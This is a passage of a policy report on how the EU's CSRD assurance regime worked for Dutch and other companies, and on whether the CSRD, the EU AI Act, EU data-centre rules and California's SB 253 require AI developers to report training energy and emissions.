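The most detailed before-and-after comparison, Kamp-Roelands's *The CSRD*, examines the annual reports of all 75 companies in the three main Amsterdam share indices for financial years 2023 and 2024. Kamp-Roelands, a professor at the University of Groningen, worked at the audit firm EY until 2021, but the study mostly counts things that anyone can check in the published reports.

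| Dutch listed companies | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with sustainability assurance, out of 75 | 45 | 63 |
| Assurance on selected indicators only | 15 | 4 |
| Limited assurance only | 37 | 59 |
| Limited assurance on some parts, reasonable on others | 5 | 4 |
| Reasonable assurance only | 3 | 0 |
| Qualified conclusions | 2 | 0 |
| Reports with an emphasis-of-matter paragraph | 2 | 59 |

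Assurance was already spreading before the CSRD. Kamp-Roelands found it at 43 percent of companies in these indices in 2020, so the share rose by about 6 percentage points a year until 2023, and then by 24 points the following year. A comparison within the sample also suggests that the directive caused the jump. Among companies large enough to fall under the rules, the number with assurance rose from 42 of 63 to 60 of 65. Among the smaller companies outside the rules, it stayed at three (out of 12 and then 10). This comparison group is tiny, and small companies differ from large ones in other ways, but a general trend toward assurance would probably have led a few more small companies to adopt it too.

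The Netherlands had not written the CSRD into national law at the time. Most of the companies applied it anyway, and only five of those in the intended scope had no assurance. Two of the five, Azerion and Flow Traders, cited the lack of a Dutch law as their reason.

Companies in other countries also reported before they had to. Luxembourg's financial regulator found that almost 60 percent of the companies it supervises had used the ESRS voluntarily for 2024, according to Mondaq's *Corporate sustainability reporting in 2025*. National regulators of listed companies examined 263 ESRS statements in 2025, and a quarter of these came from companies in countries that had not yet adopted the directive, according to the *Report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates these regulators. Large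 companies evidently prepare for a reporting duty well before it binds them, at least if they expect it to arrive, and AI developers might do the same.

Assurance also covers more under the CSRD. In 2023 a company could choose which figures to have assured, and Shell, for instance, submitted only its carbon dioxide data. The assurer now has to cover the whole mandatory statement, so a company can no longer exclude its weakest figures from assurance.

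The share of companies describing their impacts on people and the environment rose similarly, from 15 percent in a sample Frank Bold reviewed in 2024, before the new rules, to 94 percent in its 2025 sample of 100. The samples are similar but not identical, and Frank Bold campaigns for the directive and received German government funding for the work, but neither problem could plausibly produce a difference of that size. However, Frank Bold measured whether companies described their impacts, which they can do without knowing those impacts any better. EUKI's *Europe’s sustainability reporting rules are working*, a summary by the German programme that funded the study, reports that Western European companies generally had more complete data than those in Central and Eastern Europe.

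Even with a common standard, companies use their own judgement about whether to treat energy as a separate topic, and they don't all decide the same way. For ESMA's *Materiality matters (!)* (2025), national regulators read the assured statements of 91 listed companies from 23 member states. Every company treated climate change as material, but only 78 percent listed an impact, risk or opportunity that the regulators could connect to energy specifically. The other 22 percent may still have published their total energy consumption, since it is part of the climate standard.

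### The format has become more uniform

Before the CSRD, an assurer could check a report against almost any set of rules, including one the company had written itself. In 2023, according to Kamp-Roelands, 26 of the 45 Dutch assurance reports used the GRI Standards, alone or with other criteria, and 16 used only the company's own criteria. In 2024, 57 of the 63 used the same combination of the CSRD, the ESRS and the EU's rules on green investment. This helps readers, because an assurer's conclusion that nothing is materially wrong means little unless they know which rules the assurer used. In 2023, they often had to look up those rules company by company.

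Statements are also easier to search. In ESMA's sample, 89 percent of companies included a table listing the disclosure requirements they had met and where to find each one, but some left out the page numbers or gave the same wide range of pages for several items.

EY's *CSRD Barometer* (2025) reviewed 200 first-year reports, many of which EY assures, and also found the information "clearly harmonized". But EY thought that the reports seemed to "fulfill compliance requirements rather than communicating meaningfully" about strategy and impact. This seems to contradict Frank Bold's view that companies had moved "beyond box-ticking". The reviews may differ because Frank Bold mainly counted whether companies disclosed certain items, while EY commented on how the reports read. Technical prose would be less of a problem in AI energy reports for readers who only want a number in megawatt-hours.

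ESMA also found that some companies explained their choice of topics by merely repeating the scoring steps from EFRAG's guidance, without saying what they had considered about their own business. A better example defined the scores. For the extent of an environmental impact, "low" meant a problem at one location, "medium" at a few and "very high" at all of them. Readers can then at least question whether the company applied its scale correctly.

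### Companies still count different things

ESMA gives an example of how a standardised figure can fail to be comparable. The ESRS require a company to report the pay of its highest-paid individual as a ratio to the median pay of other employees. A footnote in the standard refers to an indicator from another EU law that uses the word "CEO", so some companies used the chief executive's pay even when someone else earned more. If the chief executive earns €2 million, the best-paid trader €5 million and the median employee €50,000, the ratio is 40 using the chief executive's pay and 100 using the trader's. The regulators agreed that "highest-paid individual" was correct, but by then companies had published both kinds of figure under the same label.

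Differences also arise when companies decide what to report. Under the ESRS, companies are supposed to judge their impacts "gross", meaning before counting measures that limit the harm. In ESMA's sample, 72.5 percent clearly did so. For most of the rest, the regulators couldn't tell, and a few companies said they had deducted the effect of their safeguards. A company whose chemical plant would pollute a river without its filters may have to report that impact if it judges it gross, but not if it judges it net, after counting the filters. So two companies with identical plants could publish different data.

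The ESRS have no standard for data, cybersecurity or the use of AI, so about a quarter of the companies in ESMA's sample reported an issue related to one of these as a separate topic. Others put what looked like the same issue under consumers or business conduct. PwC's *Insights from the first 100 CSRD reports*, from another firm that sells assurance, found that data governance, cybersecurity and AI were the most common subjects of company-specific disclosures. Anyone comparing what companies report about AI therefore has to look in several places.

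ING, a bank whose analysts compare companies for investors, called the first year "a messy start" in its *First CSRD disclosures* (2025) and said that discrepancies hindered comparison. Some companies found every ESRS topic material, but none of the banks did. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a mining company and a bank have different effects on the world. But an analyst outside the company can't tell whether a difference comes from the business or from the method.

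Reviews of the statements disagree even on simple counts. PwC found that about three-quarters of the companies that considered climate material had a net-zero target. Frank Bold, with a sample of the same size, found net-zero commitments at 40 percent of companies. Differences between the samples could explain part of the gap, and Frank Bold may have applied a stricter test, since it separated net-zero commitments from looser promises of carbon neutrality. On climate transition plans, Frank Bold's figure of 54 percent is close to that in EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025), a little over half. But IBR-IRE, the Belgian institute of auditors, found that nearly four in five Belgian companies reported having one. Belgian companies may be more likely to have a plan, or they may use the term more loosely.

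Most of these problems concern choices and descriptions rather than measured quantities, so they apply only partly to a duty to report two numbers per AI model. The pay ratio problem applies most, because the ratio was also a single number that the law appeared to define.

### Scope 1 and 2 compared with Scope 3

Companies mostly calculate Scope 1 and 2 emissions by multiplying their recorded fuel and electricity use by standard factors for emissions per unit. For Scope 3, they often lack physical data and start from what they spent. For example, a company that bought €10 million of servers might multiply this by an average of 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro and report 3,000 tonnes. If the same servers cost 10 percent more, the estimate also rises by 10 percent, even though the factories emitted no more than before.

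Reviewers and assurers have found problems with emissions data mainly in Scope 3. Frank Bold found that 15 percent of companies left out Scope 3 categories typical of their sector. All the Belgian companies that IBR-IRE reviewed relied on estimates somewhere in their statements, and all used transitional rules that let them postpone difficult disclosures. Accountancy Europe, a federation whose members provide much of the assurance, reviewed 52 statements in *ESRS sustainability statements* (2025). The review also lists reasons for qualified opinions on companies outside that sample, including errors and omissions in Scope 3 and reliance on unverified third-party data.

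The Dutch reports for 2023 show the same pattern. In a few of them, assurers described "key assurance matters", the parts of the work that needed most attention. Kamp-Roelands names seven companies with such matters, which included Scope 3 emissions at six of them.

One of the two qualified conclusions from that year arose from mismatched reporting boundaries. DSM-Firmenich, a nutrition and fragrance company, was formed by a merger during 2023. Its sustainability data covered the full calendar year, but its financial accounts included the merged business only from the date of the merger. KPMG, the assurer, therefore could not fully reconcile the spending data behind the Scope 3 estimate with the accounts, and could not be sure that the estimate was complete.

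Scope 2 has its own weakness. EY's British firm added a note to its 2023 assurance report on the publisher RELX because 20 percent of the company's renewable energy certificates came from foreign countries. This made RELX's claim about renewable electricity uncertain but did not affect the number of megawatt-hours it had used.

An AI developer that trains on rented machines may have to calculate its energy use from the cloud company's estimate, or even from the bill, and the result would then have the weaknesses of Scope 3 data.

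### What a clean conclusion means

An assurer who finds nothing materially wrong gives an unqualified, or "clean", conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, the assurer makes an exception for something specific, as KPMG did for DSM-Firmenich's Scope 3 data. In an emphasis-of-matter paragraph, the assurer keeps the conclusion clean but directs readers to something the company has already disclosed that they need to understand the information. A typical one points to the section where the company explains that its value-chain data contain estimates.

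In the Dutch sample, these paragraphs went from appearing in 2 of 45 assurance reports to 59 of 63 (94 percent) in a single year. Because they were so common, they didn't help readers decide which figures to doubt, and their content did little to distinguish one company from another. In 54 of the 59, the assurer referred to the limits of quantitative data, the subjectivity of the double materiality assessment, or both, in highly standardised wording based on templates from the Dutch professional body. The other five were about something more specific, such as the emissions from a particular transaction. Kamp-Roelands suggests that assurers may have dealt with uncertainties by asking companies to describe them and then referring to the description.

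None of the 63 conclusions for 2024 was qualified. Kamp-Roelands had thought there might be more qualifications, because many companies were having a full statement assured for the first time. In 2023, 21 of the 63 companies that would have to comply had no assurance at all, and another 13 had it only for selected indicators.

The lack of qualified conclusions could mean that the data were good or that the checks were weak, and it is hard to tell which. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 5 percent of draft statements contain a material error, assurers find 90 percent of these errors, and one company in twenty refuses to correct what the assurer finds. The chance that a statement receives a qualified conclusion is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.2 percent. If instead 40 percent of drafts contain a material error and assurers find only 30 percent of them, the chance is 0.4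 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.6 percent. With 63 companies, the most likely number of qualified conclusions is zero in both cases, but under 1 percent of published statements would be materially wrong in the first case and over 25 percent in the second.

ESMA's sample gives some reason to worry about the assurance. National regulators reviewed how 81 of the companies explained their materiality assessment, the process for deciding what to report, and judged 31 of the explanations inadequate. The CSRD requires assurers to give a conclusion on this process, but only two of the full sample of 91 companies received a qualified opinion, and only one of those opinions concerned the materiality assessment. The comparison is imperfect because the regulators recorded doubts, not proven breaches, and an assurer can reasonably decide that a vague description wouldn't mislead anyone. Even so, a clean conclusion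 did not guarantee an explanation that satisfied a regulator.

Assurers have also been careful about who may rely on their work. None of the Dutch assurance reports addressed the wider group of people who use sustainability information. In its report on Unilever, KPMG accepted responsibility only to the company and wrote that other readers would rely on the report at their own risk. All the assurers wrote that the information was prepared "in accordance with" the standards, which commits them to less than "fairly presented", the wording that the European audit regulators had suggested. Kamp-Roelands thinks fear of lawsuits may be the reason.

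Mandatory limited assurance may even have lowered the level of checking at the most ambitious companies. Eight Dutch companies had reasonable assurance on at least some of their data in 2023, but only four did in 2024. Philips, which had previously obtained it for all its sustainability information except the green-investment disclosures, kept it only for selected information. A company that suddenly has to get hundreds of datapoints checked may well save money by having each one checked less thoroughly. That would leave a reader who cares about only one or two of them worse off.

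### What regulators have found

Regulators' findings should be more informative than a reading of published reports because regulators can demand documents from a company, but they used this power in only about half of their first-year examinations. Of the 263 examinations of ESRS statements that ESMA counted in 2025, 137 were "interactive", meaning that the regulator asked the company or its auditor for documents or explanations. The other 126 were "desktop" examinations, done without contacting the company. A desktop examination is a good way to find a missing disclosure or a contradiction, but it will seldom reveal a wrong meter reading.

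The regulators took formal action on 60 of the 263 statements, or 23 percent, compared with 49 of the 104 statements under the old directive whose content they examined, or 47 percent. The lower rate may have causes other than better reporting. Most of the actions under the old directive concerned the EU's green-investment disclosures, where the rules were more precise and breaches were easier to establish. ESMA had also asked regulators to allow for a learning curve and make extensive use of informal measures, and they added 34 informal recommendations on ESRS statements, compared with 3 on statements under the old directive.

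The rate at which regulators take action depends on which companies they choose and how much they expect of them, as well as on the quality of the reports. Regulators took action on 41 percent of the published financial statements they examined, although these have had full audits and detailed standards for decades. A lower rate for companies' first sustainability statements would not show that those statements are more reliable than the companies' accounts.

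About 40 percent of the actions on ESRS statements concerned the climate standard, more than any other. ESMA suggests that regulators expected more of climate reporting because companies have more experience with it. The count includes both wrong emissions totals and missing explanations, so it isn't an error rate for emissions. In 55 of the 60 cases, the regulator only required a correction in a future statement, so anyone who had downloaded those companies' first-year data would have to wait for the next report to find out what was wrong. Of the other five companies, two had to reissue their statement and three had to publish a corrective note.

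France's audit regulator, H2A, interviewed ten audit firms in its first checks of completed sustainability assurance, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025*. Together these firms held 223 of the 405 French engagements that assurers had declared. The interviews covered 16 engagements, in sectors from banking to mining, and dealt with the difficulties the firms had met, whether their staff and fees were adequate, and whether they had followed H2A's guidelines. H2A scheduled the findings for September 2026.

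An interview is a much lighter check than an inspection of the assurer's files. H2A inspects such files for financial audits, concentrating on the riskier firms. In 2025 its review committee considered 44 checks of firms that audit listed companies, banks or insurers and 2 checks of independent assurance bodies, and it referred 20 of these 46 cases for investigation. It also considered 61 checks of other audit firms and referred 18. By the end of that year, H2A's investigators had received no cases about sustainability assurance. The work may have been sound, but H2A had barely begun to check it. The Dutch financial markets authority, the AFM, has likewise accepted that large companies and their audit firms need time to improve, and Kamp-Roelands thinks this may have encouraged assurers to be patient.

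The most useful evidence would be a count of the errors in emissions figures that companies corrected because assurers required it, but neither ESMA's nor H2A's figures include one. Such corrections normally happen before publication, so outsiders don't see them. If an assurer finds a site missing from a company's electricity total and the company adds it, readers see only the corrected total and a clean conclusion, as they would if the company had got it right from the start.

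### Restated emissions figures

A company restates a figure when it publishes a new value for an earlier year, and restatements are one of the few signs of error that outsiders can see. Müller's observation that many of Europe's largest listed companies corrected past emissions data in their first CSRD statements is therefore encouraging. But a company may restate its emissions because it sold a factory, adopted a better method, or found a mistake, and only a mistake shows that it had broken the rules in force at the time.

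Restatements are also a bad measure of whether assurance works, because a company has to find an error before it can correct it. In a hypothetical case, 30 of 100 companies with assurance and 30 of 100 without it have each published one wrong figure. Assurers help the first group find and restate 15 of these, while the second group finds and restates 3. That leaves 15 wrong figures in the assured group and 27 in the other, but a researcher who counted restatements would conclude that the assured data were five times worse.

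The first year of assurance also makes emissions harder to track over time. Accountancy Europe found that assurers drew attention to prior-year figures that nobody had assured, and Kamp-Roelands found that some companies excluded them even though they had obtained assurance for years. A reader comparing 2024 with 2023 may therefore be setting a checked number against an unchecked one. An apparent 10 percent fall in emissions may be a real cut or a change in how the company counts.

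Kamp-Roelands cites a 2025 study by Braam and colleagues, which found that companies with reasonable assurance had a smaller gap between what they report and how they perform. But companies choose whether to get reasonable assurance, and those with good data have less to fear from it, so the same association could appear even if the assurers had changed nothing.

### Which study would settle the question

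To show that assurance improves data, a researcher has to know what the same companies, or very similar ones, would have reported without it. The Dutch comparison of companies inside and outside the rules comes close to meeting this requirement for coverage. Researchers could try a similar test of accuracy by comparing companies just above and just below the original threshold of 500 employees. They could also compare countries that adopted the directive on time with countries that were late, but so many companies in the late countries used the ESRS anyway that the two groups may hardly differ.

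The cuts in Omnibus I create a better opportunity to test the effect of assurance. From financial year 2027, many companies will leave the regime, and some of them will probably keep publishing their energy use and emissions. A regulator or research funder could offer free limited assurance to a random half of those that do. Among the companies that remain in scope, which must have limited assurance, it could pay for a random half to have reasonable assurance on their energy figure.

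The study would also need an independent team to recalculate each company's energy use from meters, bills and property records, without knowing which group the company was in. The team would then count how many published figures were wrong by more than, say, 5 percent. If 20 percent of figures failed this test under limited assurance and 10 percent under reasonable assurance, a study with about 200 companies in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is a small share of the several thousand companies that will remain in scope.

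The team should also collect the assurers' lists of corrected errors and a record of their hours and fees. The EU gave up on reasonable assurance because of its cost, so judging that decision fairly requires knowing how much it would have cost to catch each additional error. The team could test Scope 1 and 2 emissions the same way as energy. Scope 3 emissions would need a weaker test because there is no meter to compare them with, so the team could check only whether the company had followed its stated method and used the right inputs.

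## Do existing rules already make AI developers report these figures?

Of the main rules in the EU and the United States, only the EU AI Act specifically requires developers to record the compute and energy used to train a model. Regulators can ask for these figures, but the public has no right to see them. The other rules apply to whole companies or data centres, so the reported totals combine training with other activities.

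| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who sees it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRD | Companies above the size thresholds; non-EU groups from 2029 | The company's yearly energy use and emissions | The public | Limited assurance |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models, except for some open-source ones | Training compute and energy for each model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | None required |
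| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Operators of data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Each data centre's yearly energy use | Authorities; the EU publishes totals by country | None required |
| California's SB 253 | US companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | The company's yearly Scope 1 and 2 emissions | The public | Limited assurance, waived for 2026 |

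### The CSRD and company totals

The CSRD will probably apply to the largest AI developers, but not for some years. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so they come under the rules for non-EU groups, which require those with high enough European sales to start reporting in 2029. Raimonde and Maxwell expect the directive to cover both companies by then, though they warn that the EU could delay or weaken it again. A large EU subsidiary may have to report sooner, but a sales subsidiary in Dublin would report on its own activities, and the group probably trains its models elsewhere.

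The ordinary thresholds are a poor fit for AI developers because one of them counts employees, and training a large model takes many chips but relatively few people. A European developer with 600 staff could run one of the largest training jobs on the continent without having to publish a sustainability statement.

Even a company that does report gives one energy total for the year. Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that "there's no line item for AI" in most or any of the tech industry's sustainability reports. If a cloud company reported using 30,000 gigawatt-hours one year and 33,000 the next, the increase could come from training, from more people using chatbots, or from video streaming. A training run of 10 gigawatt-hours, as in the earlier example, would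 make up 0.03 percent of the first year's total.

If a developer rents its computers, its energy total may leave out training altogether, because the electricity it uses there normally counts only towards its Scope 3 emissions.

### The AI Act's documentation duties

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under the Act's *Annex XI*, this documentation must include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

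This makes the duty easier to meet, but the energy figure may then add no information to the compute figure. If a developer understates its compute by 20 percent and derives the energy from it, the energy figure will also be about 20 percent too low. A regulator would not find the error by comparing the two, because they would agree.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a Model Documentation Form that developers can use to record all this. Oliver and Bommasani chaired the working group that wrote the code's chapter on transparency. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The form has separate columns for the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for these models), national authorities, and "downstream" companies that build products on the model.

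| Entry in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
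| Compute for a sample task once the model is trained | At least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Methods behind the compute and energy figures | A short description | The same | Nothing |

Developers have to send the form to an authority only if the AI Office requests it, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. The request must give a legal basis and a purpose, and it can cover only the entries strictly necessary for the authority's work at that moment. Whoever receives the figures must keep them confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require it. Developers must also keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market, so a regulator could look into a doubtful figure long after training ended.

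Nobody outside the company has to check the form before a regulator sees it. Signatories promise to control the quality of the information themselves. The AI Office could still do a rough check because it can ask for the number of days each type of chip was in use. If a developer used 200,000 chip-days (4.8 million chip-hours) at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the training energy should be around 7,200 megawatt-hours, so a reported figure of 700 would look far too low. A national authority would find this check much harder because it gets only a range for the training time and an order of magnitude for the compute.

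A developer may also write "N/A" for training energy if it can't estimate the figure because a cloud or hardware company hasn't supplied critical information. It must then say what kind of information is missing. Developers should rarely need this option, because they normally know which chips they rented and for how long, and Annex XI lets them estimate energy from that. But neither the Act nor the form specifies how hard a developer must try to get the missing data.

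The form covers inference more narrowly. Developers record the compute for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), and the hardware they used to measure it. Oliver and Bommasani explain that energy use during inference depends on more than the model. A regulator can therefore see how much compute a model needs for a given task, but to estimate its total consumption, the regulator would also need to know how much people use it and on which machines.

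Companies that build on a model are entitled to much less. The AI Act's *Annex XII* lists what they must receive, including the model's architecture, number of parameters and information on the training data, but no compute or energy figures. A bank that wants to count its use of a chatbot in its Scope 3 emissions can't use the Act to get these figures from the developer. Sasha Luccioni, whose research on disclosure found few published figures, told Raimonde and Maxwell that many people who want to consider sustainability when they choose AI are "flying blind".

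The documentation duty doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the model's parameters and meets other conditions. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for this exemption. An open model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, could therefore have no energy record. The exemption is less of a problem for compute reporting, since outsiders can often estimate the compute from a published model and a description of its training data. Someone who adapts an existing model and becomes legally responsible for the new version has to document only the adaptation.

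The Act also requires developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, so regulators don't have to ask which models have reached it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include their compute.

Developers have more time to document older models. For those launched before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027, according to *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 overview by the law firm White & Case. The EU can also consider energy consumption when deciding whether to classify a model as having systemic risk. White & Case see this as a reason for developers to use less energy, but it could equally be a reason to choose a method of calculating energy use that produces a low figure.

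The EU has not yet settled on a method for measuring AI's energy use. The Commission has the power to adopt one and has sought research on the subject, but until it adopts one, developers describe whatever method they chose. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the standards the Commission requested on the subject have not been delivered, so the detailed requirements for documenting AI's energy efficiency remain undefined. Two developers could report quite different figures for the same training run and both comply.

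### Data-centre reporting in the EU

The EU also collects energy figures from data centres, under a 2023 revision of its Energy Efficiency Directive. Operators report once a year if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The reports cover total energy use, the computing equipment's share of it, water use, waste heat and renewable power. Many operators failed to report in the first round, in 2024.

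The threshold is low enough to include any site where a developer could train a large model. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would draw about 15 megawatts with their cooling, and the chips and servers alone would draw more than twenty times the threshold. Germany set a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, according to White & Case. The directive also places further duties on larger sites. For instance, those that have used an average of more than 85 terajoules a year (about 24 gigawatt-hours) over three years need a formal energy management system.

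Operators can take these figures from their meters, but they don't have to report which customers used the electricity or whether those customers were training models. The country totals published from the EU's database help show how fast demand is growing, but they aren't broken down by developer. Data centres outside the EU don't report to the database, even if models that Europeans use are trained there.

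### California's SB 253

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, known as SB 253, was the first of these laws to set a deadline for OpenAI and Anthropic to report emissions. It covers public and private US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in total annual revenue. Marketplace puts the number at about 2,500, including the big AI companies. Covered companies must report emissions from all their operations, including those outside California. A developer formed in France or China has no duty under the law, though its American subsidiary might.

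The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, had planned to collect the first Scope 1 and 2 figures on 10 August 2026. It withdrew its draft regulation in June and moved the deadline to 10 November, according to an earlier *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale's October *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) reports that the final regulation took effect on 12 October. Companies therefore had less than a month to file under it.

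CARB set lenient requirements for the first year. Under its guidance, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), a company could submit an existing report, figures it had given to another programme, or a completed CARB template. It could use any credible set of factors to convert electricity into emissions. CARB encouraged but did not require companies to describe their methods and reporting boundaries. The statute calls for limited assurance from 2026, but CARB accepted reports without it.

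A company that wasn't collecting emissions data on 5 December 2024, and wasn't planning to, didn't have to report any figures. CARB asked it to send a statement on company letterhead explaining this instead. This made reporting a formality for such companies, but CARB allowed it for one year only. Debevoise's *CARB Releases Guidance and Voluntary Intake Platform for 2026 GHG Reporting* (2026), by another law firm, adds that CARB will publish both the reports and the letters that companies upload to its online platform, so outsiders will be able to see which of those companies reported no figures.

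The rules will probably get stricter. Fenwick, also a law firm, expects companies that sent a letter to report from 2027. CARB's early plans for that year include limited assurance of Scope 1 and 2 figures, according to Mondaq. The *SB 253 Compliance Roadmap* from Terrascope, which sells help with emissions reporting, gives 2030 as the start of reasonable assurance. California therefore still plans the move from limited to reasonable assurance that the EU dropped in Omnibus I.

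Even a well-checked SB 253 report would leave energy use uncertain because the law covers emissions. Suppose a company reports 100,000 tonnes of emissions from electricity. It used about 286 gigawatt-hours if its grid emits 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, or 250 if the grid emits 0.4 kilograms. A reader who doesn't know which factor the company chose can't tell which energy figure is right, and neither would show how much of the electricity was used for training.

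### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

SB 253 was also supposed to cover Scope 3 emissions from 2027. Business groups sued, arguing among other things that the law violates the US Constitution's First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first reports were due, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court let the Scope 1 and 2 requirement stand but found the Scope 3 requirement likely unconstitutional.

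American courts review such laws more or less strictly depending on the kind of speech involved. The court treated Scope 1 and 2 disclosures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. A law on commercial speech must serve a substantial interest, and the court accepted two: giving investors accurate emissions data and reducing emissions. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by 7 to 8 percent. They also rejected the argument that California should have made its own estimates instead.

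The court decided that Scope 3 emissions come from other companies' conduct, so reporting them isn't commercial speech. California therefore had to meet a much harder test, strict scrutiny, by showing that the duty was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the state failed. Because third parties hold the data on Scope 3 emissions, a company must either collect it from suppliers and other businesses in its value chain or estimate the emissions from substitutes such as industry averages. The court considered neither method accurate enough to justify compulsion when the state could encourage voluntary reports or produce estimates itself. The judges also thought that Scope 3 emissions were too weakly linked to investors' decisions, and that California had offered no evidence that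 reporting would reduce emissions.

The CSRD's record supports the court's doubts about accuracy, since reviewers and assurers found most of the problems with emissions data in Scope 3. But weak data could also be a reason to require better data, which is roughly what the CSRD does by letting companies use estimates while they improve their methods.

The ruling isn't final. A divided panel was deciding whether to block the law while the case continues, so the judges considered only which side was likely to win. A larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court could still take up the case. The lower court must also decide whether the Scope 3 duty is "severable", meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can stay in force without it. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 duty could end as well, a few months after companies first complied with it.

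### Who reports the emissions from rented computers?

The loss of Scope 3 matters more for AI developers than for most companies because many AI developers rent the computers they train on. Raimonde and Maxwell report that OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and that the two developers might choose to classify the resulting emissions as Scope 3.

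Neither SB 253's definitions nor CARB's guidance for 2026 has a specific rule on rented AI chips, so that classification is an inference from the general definitions. Scope 2 covers emissions from electricity that the reporting company has "purchased or acquired" and consumed. A cloud company normally owns the machines, buys the power and runs the cooling. The developer buys a service, computing time, and the electricity is one of the cloud company's costs in providing it. On this reading, emissions from the electricity belong in the cloud company's Scope 2 and the developer's Scope 3.

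Which scope the electricity falls under could depend on the contract. If a developer leases a whole building, runs the equipment and pays the utility directly, it has bought and used the electricity itself, so Scope 2 seems right. Many arrangements fall between this and renting cloud computing, such as a data centre that a cloud company builds and operates for a single customer. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical machines and report very different Scope 2 emissions because their contracts differ.

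Suppose a developer's offices use 20 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year and its rented computers use 5,000. At 0.35 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the offices account for 7,000 tonnes and the computers for 1.75 million. If the computers fall under Scope 3, the developer can correctly report 7,000 tonnes under SB 253, or 0.4 percent of the combined total.

The other 99.6 percent may still be reported, because the cloud company has to include it in its own Scope 1 or 2 figures if it is an American company above the revenue threshold. For example, SpaceX powers its Colossus data centres near Memphis with gas turbines, and Anthropic pays billions to use their computing capacity. By the reasoning above, the emissions from the turbines are SpaceX's Scope 1 and part of Anthropic's Scope 3. SpaceX would report them to California in a total that also covered everything else the company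 does, from rockets to its own AI models, so the total wouldn't show how much was due to Anthropic.

The court's reasoning about third parties fits this situation less well than most. The judges had in mind "diffuse third-party conduct", and an estimate of the emissions from thousands of suppliers would be unreliable. But a developer with three cloud suppliers can ask each of them for meter readings and make supplying them a condition of contracts worth billions. The electricity is also one of the main inputs to its product. The ruling still applies to Scope 3 as a whole, so a developer that classifies its rented computing there can rely on it.

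The ruling could also affect an American law on training figures, though this too is an inference. The third-party objection seems not to apply to training compute, which describes what the developer did, wherever the machines were. This is less certain for training energy if the cloud company holds the meter data. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring the cloud company to report the electricity and the developer to report the compute. It would still have to explain why investors or someone else needed a figure for each model, since the court accepted the Scope 1 and 2 duty partly because investors use company totals.

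### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed

Before the deadline, an Anthropic spokesperson told Raimonde and Maxwell that the company was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting firm, to measure its footprint and comply with SB 253. OpenAI's spokesperson said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners. Both companies were also hiring for sustainability reporting. Maura Hodge, who leads KPMG's sustainability work in the US, said there was still no standard way to measure emissions from training a large language model.

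It is unclear what either company filed, or whether one of them sent a letter instead. Marketplace's story, published six days after the deadline, gave no figures from either company. On 2 December, the legal group ClientEarth and the technology advocacy group Leitmotiv complained to the UN Human Rights Council's independent experts about OpenAI's emissions. Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the groups fault OpenAI for a lack of public documentation of its emissions and its plans to reduce them. The groups used their own estimate of OpenAI's emissions.

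Bot Mutiny gives that estimate as more than 127 million tons by 2030, while Nowak and van Veen (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, give 115.78 million metric tons for 2026 to 2030. The most likely explanation for the difference is that someone converted metric tons into the smaller US ton, since 115.78 million metric tons equals 127.6 million US tons. Both accounts compare this five-year total with the combined emissions of Norway and Ireland in a single year, but the estimate averages about 23 million metric tons a year.

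The estimate covers the electricity for data centres, their construction, and components such as chips. A Scope 1 and 2 report from OpenAI could give a figure hundreds of times smaller, and both figures could be correct for what they cover. A filing under SB 253 might therefore do little to settle the argument unless OpenAI also said how it had accounted for the computers it rents.

### American proposals and laws on data centres

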